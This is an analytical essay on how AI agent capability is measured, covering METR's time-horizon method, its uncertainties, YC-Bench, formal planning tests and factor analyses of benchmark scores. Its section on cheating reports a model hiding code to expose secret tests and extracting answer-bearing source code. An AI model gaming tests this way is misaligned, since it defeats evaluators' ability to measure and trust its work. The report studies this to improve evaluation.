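1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
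2. The AI agent attempts every task six times, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can produce. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it passes through 80%.

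The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\log_2 t - \log_2 h_{50})}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose an invented agent tries five tasks six times each:

| Human time | Successes out of 6 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 94% |
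| 16 minutes | 4 | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 2 | 21% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 0 | 6% |

The best fit has $\beta \approx 0.67$ and a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes. The chance of success reaches 80% when the exponent falls to $-\ln 4$, or about −1.39. This happens when the task length is halved just over twice from 64 minutes, so the 80% time horizon is about 15 minutes.

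This is the one-ability formula from item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. A time horizon is therefore a general ability score for the kind of work in the test, converted into hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can check the results.

### Neither running time nor lookahead

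A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish them sooner. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need to look up fewer things. A job that takes a person all day because she has to learn a programming library may be quick for a model that can already use it. The contractors timed on the tasks also start without background, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

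The measure doesn't show how far ahead the agent plans, either. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. The agent has to remember what it has tried, but it may succeed by fixing each fault as it appears. In other tasks, a careless early choice, such as a badly organised database, could ruin work done hours later. Success on either kind of task raises the score. Because the task designer supplies the goal, success also doesn't show how much weight the agent would give to distant consequences if it had a choice.

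*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary for general readers, suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. Poor planning could explain this, but in the experiment where models kept a running total, they showed the same weakness when they were given the plan.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

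In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Some models got very different results. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models hadn't changed, so these differences come mainly from the choice of tasks and from chance variation between runs. The estimated speed of progress changed as well:

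| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row barely moves partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.)

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed more. METR's averages leave out people who failed, and accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

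A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

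The strongest models soon approached the limit of what the task suite could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

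### How cheating changed one model's score

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended far more on how METR treated cheating than on any of these details. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

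| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the runs that ended in cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Under the usual rule, such a run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

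A capability score is meant to measure what a system can do, but this one varied more than twentyfold depending on how the model's cheating was treated. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A model could therefore get a low time horizon because its ability is modest, or because it is more capable but takes forbidden shortcuts. The second kind of model may be more dangerous, and an evaluator can't distinguish the two from the time horizon alone.

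### Ord's model of failure

A job that matters usually needs better than even odds. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% time horizon to stricter ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional $h_{50}$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}.$$

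Setting this to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32\,h_{50}$, so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR's figures are well below a third. tdo (2025) collected the numbers for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 in *tdko's Shortform*. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 uses METR's estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% predicted by Ord's model | 80% according to METR | METR's 80% as a share of its 50% |
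|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |

The last row is the least certain. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, and Cotra's figure of about 12 hours dates from just after that. But using 12 hours instead of 14.5 would still give a ratio of only 9%, if the 80% figure stayed the same.

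The likely reason is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for an AI system. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which GPT-5 should complete about half the time. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been like an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result six times in a row.

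Such differences flatten the curve. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on average once every 100 hours on half of its tasks and once every 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% time horizon is about two hours, but its 80% time horizon is only 15 minutes, or 13% as long. Ord's assumption holds within each half but not across all the tasks combined.

Repeated runs can help explain a low score. An agent that mainly makes random slips should have mixed results on the same task, while one that lacks some fact or skill should fail it every time. GPT-5's results look more like missing skills than random slips, although repeated runs can't show whether it lacked knowledge of the subject or the ability to plan.

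### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By mid-2026, METR could no longer use its tasks to set an upper limit on what the best models could do. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments. In November METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, but limited this claim to verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check.

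*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the time horizon and added a composite index called MCI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and tasks that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal got both figures through The Information, another news outlet. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024.

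The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

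These results don't yet show that judgment is a separate dimension. If all the models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on checkable tasks, the judgment tasks could just be harder, and a single ability could still predict performance on both. Better evidence would be one model doing better than another on checkable tasks but worse on tasks that need judgment. Researchers look for patterns like this with factor analyses of many benchmarks.

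The way models are trained may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a program can check the answers. If training is a cause, the gap might shrink once developers find a way to score open-ended work.

Even if judgment turns out to be separate, it may not correspond to planning horizon. Scoring a philosophical argument requires no plan. To design a useful test, a model has to predict what the test would reveal and what METR's researchers would value. This more closely resembles predicting hidden facts and human preferences, which models did poorly on in CivWorldBench, than planning does. Choosing a research direction is closer to planning because the results may take months to arrive, but the choice still depends on how well the model predicts them.

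### Naam's objection from company data

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. METR hasn't measured every model in the comparison, so he estimates the missing time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's.

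The best models available on 1 September 2026 have an estimated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' own horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would predict by extrapolating METR's chart.

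Some of this criticism applies to the extrapolation, not to METR's measurements. METR had already warned that its older suite was unreliable above 16 hours, and 26.7 hours is well beyond that. METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, and that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold difference between two kinds of work is within that range.

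Naam replies to three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks would strongly affect 80% time horizons. Suppose an agent completes 90% of possible ten-minute tasks, but 15% of the tasks it gets are impossible. Its overall success rate is 76.5%, so its 80% time horizon is under ten minutes. If a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, the agent would never get above 80%, and improving the model would not lengthen its 80% time horizon. Comparing 50% time horizons would reduce this problem.

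These objections don't refute Naam's central point that forecasters can't assume an agent that completes a software task in a test will also handle equally long work in a company. Forecasters should therefore state the domain when they report a time horizon, as they should for fidelity.

### A simulated year of running a company

Some tests come closer to measuring planning because early choices affect what is possible later. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with \$200,000. It accepts contracts, assigns employees to them and pays wages. Its objective is to have as much money as possible at the end of the year, so the designers have set the goal's horizon.

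Several rules reward foresight. Completing a client's contracts builds trust, which cuts the work on later contracts by up to half and gives access to better ones. It also slightly reduces trust with every other client, so the agent has to choose which clients to build trust with. Each completed contract permanently raises the wages of the employees who worked on it. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer good pay but add so much work after the agent accepts that it will almost certainly miss the deadline. The agent then loses 35% of the advertised payment. It has to infer which clients are dishonest from its own failures, because it never learns this directly.

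He and colleagues tested twelve models, three times each: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.4, three Gemini 3 and 3.1 models, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20. Only five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with \$1.27 million, GLM-5 with \$1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over \$1 million, each at least twice as much as any of the other nine models. By about the sixtieth day, the best models had concentrated on one or two clients and were pulling ahead.

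A poor result in YC-Bench doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is short-sighted. The main cause of bankruptcy, in 47% of cases, was failing to identify dishonest clients, and half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. This is an error about a hidden fact, so an agent that cares a great deal about its money in December could still go bankrupt in April because it trusted the wrong client.

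Memory also matters, because the harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation and an agent has to use a notebook to retain anything longer. Notebook use predicted success better than anything else He and colleagues examined. An agent that can fit the whole year in its context might not need a notebook, so the ranking could change in a different harness.

### Plans that ignore their own preconditions

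YC-Bench shows how much money an agent ends up with, but not which of its decisions were wrong. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 small problems written in a formal planning language, ten of which have no solution. The models get a description of each problem in ordinary English, including all the rules, such as that a server can take on more data only if it has free space. A program then checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

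In the offline version, a model writes out a complete plan. In the online version, it acts step by step through tools, some of which let it inspect the current state without changing it. Any forbidden action ends the attempt.

The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable problems offline, but no combination solved more than 40% online. Yet an online agent can always read the description, write a complete plan and carry it out within the limit on tool calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore attribute the lower online success rate to the agents, not the environment. Most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met, and the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it.

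These errors come from acting on a wrong or outdated picture of the current state, rather than from a short planning horizon or ignorance of the rules. The agents had the rules, which world-model research calls the transition function, in writing.

The models also recognised an unsolvable problem in fewer than 10% of attempts, although they almost never gave up on a solvable one. Like agent Y in the break-in example, they overestimated their chances.

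The study used four models from two families, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared. The success rates are therefore probably lower than the best systems of late 2026 could achieve. The study also ended an attempt after one forbidden action, whereas most software would return an error message and let the agent try again.

### Model or harness

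METR measures a model together with its harness. Before the main test, METR staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a suitable harness, sometimes one made by the model's developer. A time horizon is therefore an estimate of what the model can do with a reasonable harness, and a better one might lengthen it.

In METR's own comparison, the testing software made little difference. When METR moved from its old software to a new one, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did measurably worse on the old tasks. On the new tasks, the three models it compared had almost the same time horizons with both. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried six prompting methods and three agent designs, and similarly found that success depended more on the model than on either. Some of the elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as much text as a direct question, with no clear gain.

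ARC-AGI-3 gives the opposite result. This test from the ARC Prize Foundation puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to build a world model and use it within the same test. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, so which model looks better depends on the setup used for Astra.

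A harness seems to matter most when it supplies something the model lacks, as the manual and tools did for GPT-5.6 Sol in CivWorldBench. The prompting methods in the formal planning test added no new information about the problem and hardly helped.

### Finding the cause of a failed long task

Two agents can have the same time horizon for different reasons. To find out why an agent fails, an evaluator can supply one missing ingredient at a time and repeat the task:

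| What the agent may lack | Likely pattern of failure | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject or of hidden facts | Fails the same tasks every time | Supply the facts, such as a list of dishonest clients |
| The ability to plan | Fails the same tasks every time | Supply a plan |
| Reliability | Succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others | Let the agent check its work and retry |
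| Memory or tools from the harness | Does well at first, then repeats old mistakes | Supply lasting notes or better tools |

The causes can interact. Giving an agent a plan also gives it some of the knowledge used to make the plan, and an agent that forgets may plan well but from outdated facts. The pattern of failure can therefore suggest a cause, but testing that cause requires making the change in the last column.

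None of these changes would show how much weight the agent gives to distant results. An evaluator could test that in YC-Bench by giving the agent all the hidden facts and changing only the game's end date. Building trust with a client takes weeks to bring any benefit, so it is worth much less in a one-month game than in a one-year game. An agent that takes account of the end date should choose different contracts in the two games, while one that follows a fixed routine would choose the same ones.

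## Whether benchmark scores show one capability or several

Models that do well on science questions usually do well on programming, long documents and office work too, so one general score captures most of the differences between released models. Fidelity and planning horizon might follow the same pattern, in which case an evaluator who already had that score would gain little by measuring either.

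*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a single score. It fits the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gives each model a single ability score. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index the same way.

They then used these abilities to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For a model with ability $C$, the predicted time horizon in minutes is $e^{3.69C - 4.58}$. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives a prediction of about three hours, while METR's figure at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. Single benchmarks usually explained less of the variation, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had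 enough data.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between columns. With one factor, the model is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

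where $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, $g_i$ is its general ability, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it reflects that ability), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything specific to that score. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one set of loadings roughly reproduces all the correlations, a single general factor is enough. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this with the opposite extreme, in which every benchmark measures its own ability and no two benchmarks correlate.

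Principal component analysis is a related method. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each sum is its eigenvalue. Twelve benchmarks, each rescaled to a variance of 1, have a total variance of 12, so a first component with an eigenvalue of 9.53 accounts for 79.4% of the total.

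Those figures come from Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). (This is a different Zhu from the one who wrote about world models.) The paper uses data from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors are real. They generate many random tables of the same size as the data and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue easily exceeded its threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule, the twelve benchmarks measure one thing. However, a real second factor can fail this test if it is weak, particularly when the table has only 96 rows.

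### One large factor in most studies

Other researchers found a similar pattern in different data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten standard benchmarks and found loadings above 0.76 for all of them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a collection of scores called WILD. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 kinds of reasoning task from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), analysed the newer benchmarks in the Epoch index.

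| Analysis | Data | Share of variance in the largest factor or component | Number that parallel analysis supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 reasoning tasks | 72% (of shared variance only) | 5 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD | almost 70% | up to 3 |
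| Burnham | Epoch AI's benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half | 1, with a borderline second |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the analyses used different methods. Burnham also had to fill in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. But in every analysis the first factor is much larger than any other.

AI models rank only slightly more consistently across benchmarks on the same subject than across benchmarks on different subjects. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

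Burnham's second component gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague he showed it to recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their errors, with their single scale underestimating Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and overestimating several Claude models on a test with images.

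This component seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on more than planning ability. Computer-use tasks do take many steps, but a long planning horizon doesn't explain why a model would be bad at interpreting images.

### Correlations from size and release date

Two unrelated abilities will correlate across models if developers improve both every year. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared trend and an independent component with a variance of 1. If the models span several years and the trend has a variance of 4, the correlation between the scores is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models from one season, the trend might have a variance of only 0.25, which would lower the correlation to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the two abilities are equally separate in both groups.

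Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain why it finds such a strong correlation between METR's time horizons and scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. For the same reason, the 85% in the Rosetta Stone paper probably overstates how well a general index would distinguish the time horizons of models released in the same month.

Kearns removed the trend with model size by predicting each task score from the number of parameters and analysing only the prediction errors. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

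Kearns also argues that including size in the factor model removes the dominant factor. The two largest factors then explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one factor explaining 72%. However, Kearns had also transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with ability, and the transformed scores gave almost the same result without size, 41% and 37%. The split therefore came almost entirely from the transformation. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. So the first factor's apparent dominance can depend on how the scores are scaled.

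Parameter counts are mostly secret for recent models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In a three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The drop of 14.9 points is uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7), and parallel analysis still supported only one factor. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods, so the 59.6% figure may be too low.

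### Several factors in a prediction test

A factor too weak to pass parallel analysis might still improve predictions. Zhu tested this for each of the twelve benchmarks:

1. Set the benchmark aside and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, summarise the other eleven benchmarks in three factors and learn to predict the missing score from them.
3. Predict the missing scores in the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
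4. Do the same with the plain average of the eleven benchmarks in place of the three factors.

The main comparison covered four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tasks. The plain average explained 77% of the variation in their scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the plain average. Using two, four or five factors also beat the average.

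These results came from ridge regression, a linear method that predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the average did, raising the error by 0.23 and 0.18. A tree sorts models into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions about factor values, then predicts from the scores in each group. With only 96 configurations and three factors, the groups soon become very small. The tree methods were also less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average. Their reversal is therefore weak evidence against a second dimension, but Zhu's plan didn't specify a method, so the positive result is less secure than its interval suggests.

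The gain also wasn't specific to professional work, since it averaged 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks. The test shows that the twelve scores contain somewhat more information than their average. It can't show that professional ability is separate from academic ability, because when Zhu set aside one professional benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors.

### Whether the general factor is shrinking

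The general factor could weaken as developers specialise. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has begun. He divided models into four periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
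| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before answering, so specialisation is a plausible explanation, but four models are far too few to show it. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample can't confirm a second factor. When he analysed all 22 models together, the first component accounted for 93% of the variance.

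By then, the best models also scored close to the maximum on three of these benchmarks. If every model scores between 90% and 95%, the differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Zhu's data from July 2026, with more models and harder tests, still had one dominant factor.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. However, when five benchmarks contribute equally to a component, subtracting it forces each model's remainders to add up to zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25 even if they are pure noise. The positive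 correlations are more interesting, and include MATH with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and GSM8K with HumanEval.

### Systems trained for one ability

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. He treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's effort on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

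The difference matters for a system built to be strong on only one dimension. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.8 across released models, a model two standard deviations above average on the first will be about 1.6 above average on the second. That estimate assumes the model comes from a similar population. If the correlation is contingent, a developer who works only on the first ability could raise it by two standard deviations without changing the second. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, was an exception to the correlation by design, and Scientist AI would be another.

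A comparison of two training stages shows how a correlation can break. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists some of Anthropic's figures:

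| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 does before reinforcement learning, but has a much lower capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their indices were 130, 133 and 140. Low loss is a kind of fidelity, so this measure of prediction diverges from general capability once developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. It is a narrow kind of fidelity because it concerns the next piece of text rather than the effects of actions, and it describes the model before the training that turned it into a product. The figures therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the finished models' predictions, planning or reliability.

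According to oaoage, Anthropic also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. More generally, once a regulator restricts one measure, developers have a reason to build systems that are low on that measure and high on the others, so the old correlation no longer holds for the systems they release.

### What the benchmarks leave out

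Factor analysis can only find dimensions along which the chosen tests differ. Exam marks in physics, chemistry and mathematics might show one strong factor, but they couldn't show whether musical ability is separate. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, physics problems, scientific programming, long documents, instruction following, customer service and work in a computer terminal, but none of them scores a model's predictions of what an action would change.

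The science questions test knowledge that a good world model might use, but an AI system could answer many of them from memory. Like METR's tasks, the terminal and customer-service tasks give one score for prediction, planning and execution combined, and they don't measure how much weight an agent gives to distant consequences.

Zhu's three factors illustrate how hard it is to find such a dimension in the data. After the adjustment for release date, the terminal tasks and a test of professional work loaded highly on one factor, which might suggest an ability to complete long tasks. But a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers also loaded on it, at 0.69. The other two factors, which mainly reflect academic questions and hard physics, can't represent fidelity either.

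Scores on unusual tests sometimes have little correlation with general capability. On CivWorldBench, scores for forecasting quantities closely followed a general capability index, while scores for ranking civilizations' traits hardly did. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models. The average score across all three had a correlation of 0.86 with general capability, but scores on one of them, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. METR's judgment tasks might be another exception, but establishing that would require scores from many more models.

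To find out whether fidelity and planning horizon are separate factors, researchers would need to run several tests of each on the same models. With only one test of each, they couldn't tell a real difference between the two properties from a quirk of the tests. The models should include some that developers deliberately trained to be strong on one property and weak on the other, since there may be too few of these among ordinary releases.

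### When a second score improves predictions of harm

Even if the two properties are separate, measuring both is useful only if it improves a decision. A measure has incremental validity if adding it improves the prediction of some outcome that the first measure already predicts. Suppose two measures have a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other, and correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with harm. The share of the variation in harm that the best weighted sum explains is

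$$R^2_{\text{both}} = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2},$$

and the share that their equal-weight average explains is

$$R^2_{\text{average}} = \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{2(1+r_{12})}.$$

None of the studies of benchmark scores used harm as an outcome, so the correlations in this table are invented. The two measures correlate at 0.5 with each other in every row.

| Correlation of measure 1 with harm | Correlation of measure 2 with harm | Measure 1 alone explains | Equal-weight average explains | Both explain |
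|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 49% | 33% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 49% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 9% | 0% | 36% |

In the first row, the two measures together explain 49% of the variation, while their average explains only 33%. But measure 1 explains 49% by itself, and measure 2 adds only 0.3 percentage points. The average does worse because it gives half the weight to measure 2, which should have almost none. To show that a second measure is worth collecting, an evaluator therefore has to compare the pair with the better single measure as well as with the average.

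Averaging the two measures loses nothing when they predict harm equally well. In the third row, where they predict it almost equally well, averaging loses one percentage point. In a linear model, two separate scores predict better than their average only if they should have different weights.

The last row is the most favourable to a two-part assessment, and it may be realistic for accidents. Better fidelity tends to prevent mistakes, while a longer planning horizon can make a mistake more harmful. If planning horizon correlates at 0.3 with the harm from accidents and fidelity at −0.3, the average of the two measures explains none of the variation in harm because their effects cancel, but the two measures used separately in one model explain 36% of it.

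A second measure can also appear useful just because the first one is noisy. Suppose harm depends on a single ability and has a correlation of 0.7 with it, and two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with that ability. One test explains 40% of the variation in harm and the two together explain 44%, although both measure the same ability. The average of the two tests also explains 44%. An evaluator can guard against mistaking this gain for evidence of a second ability by checking whether the two separate scores predict better than their average, as Zhu did with benchmark scores.

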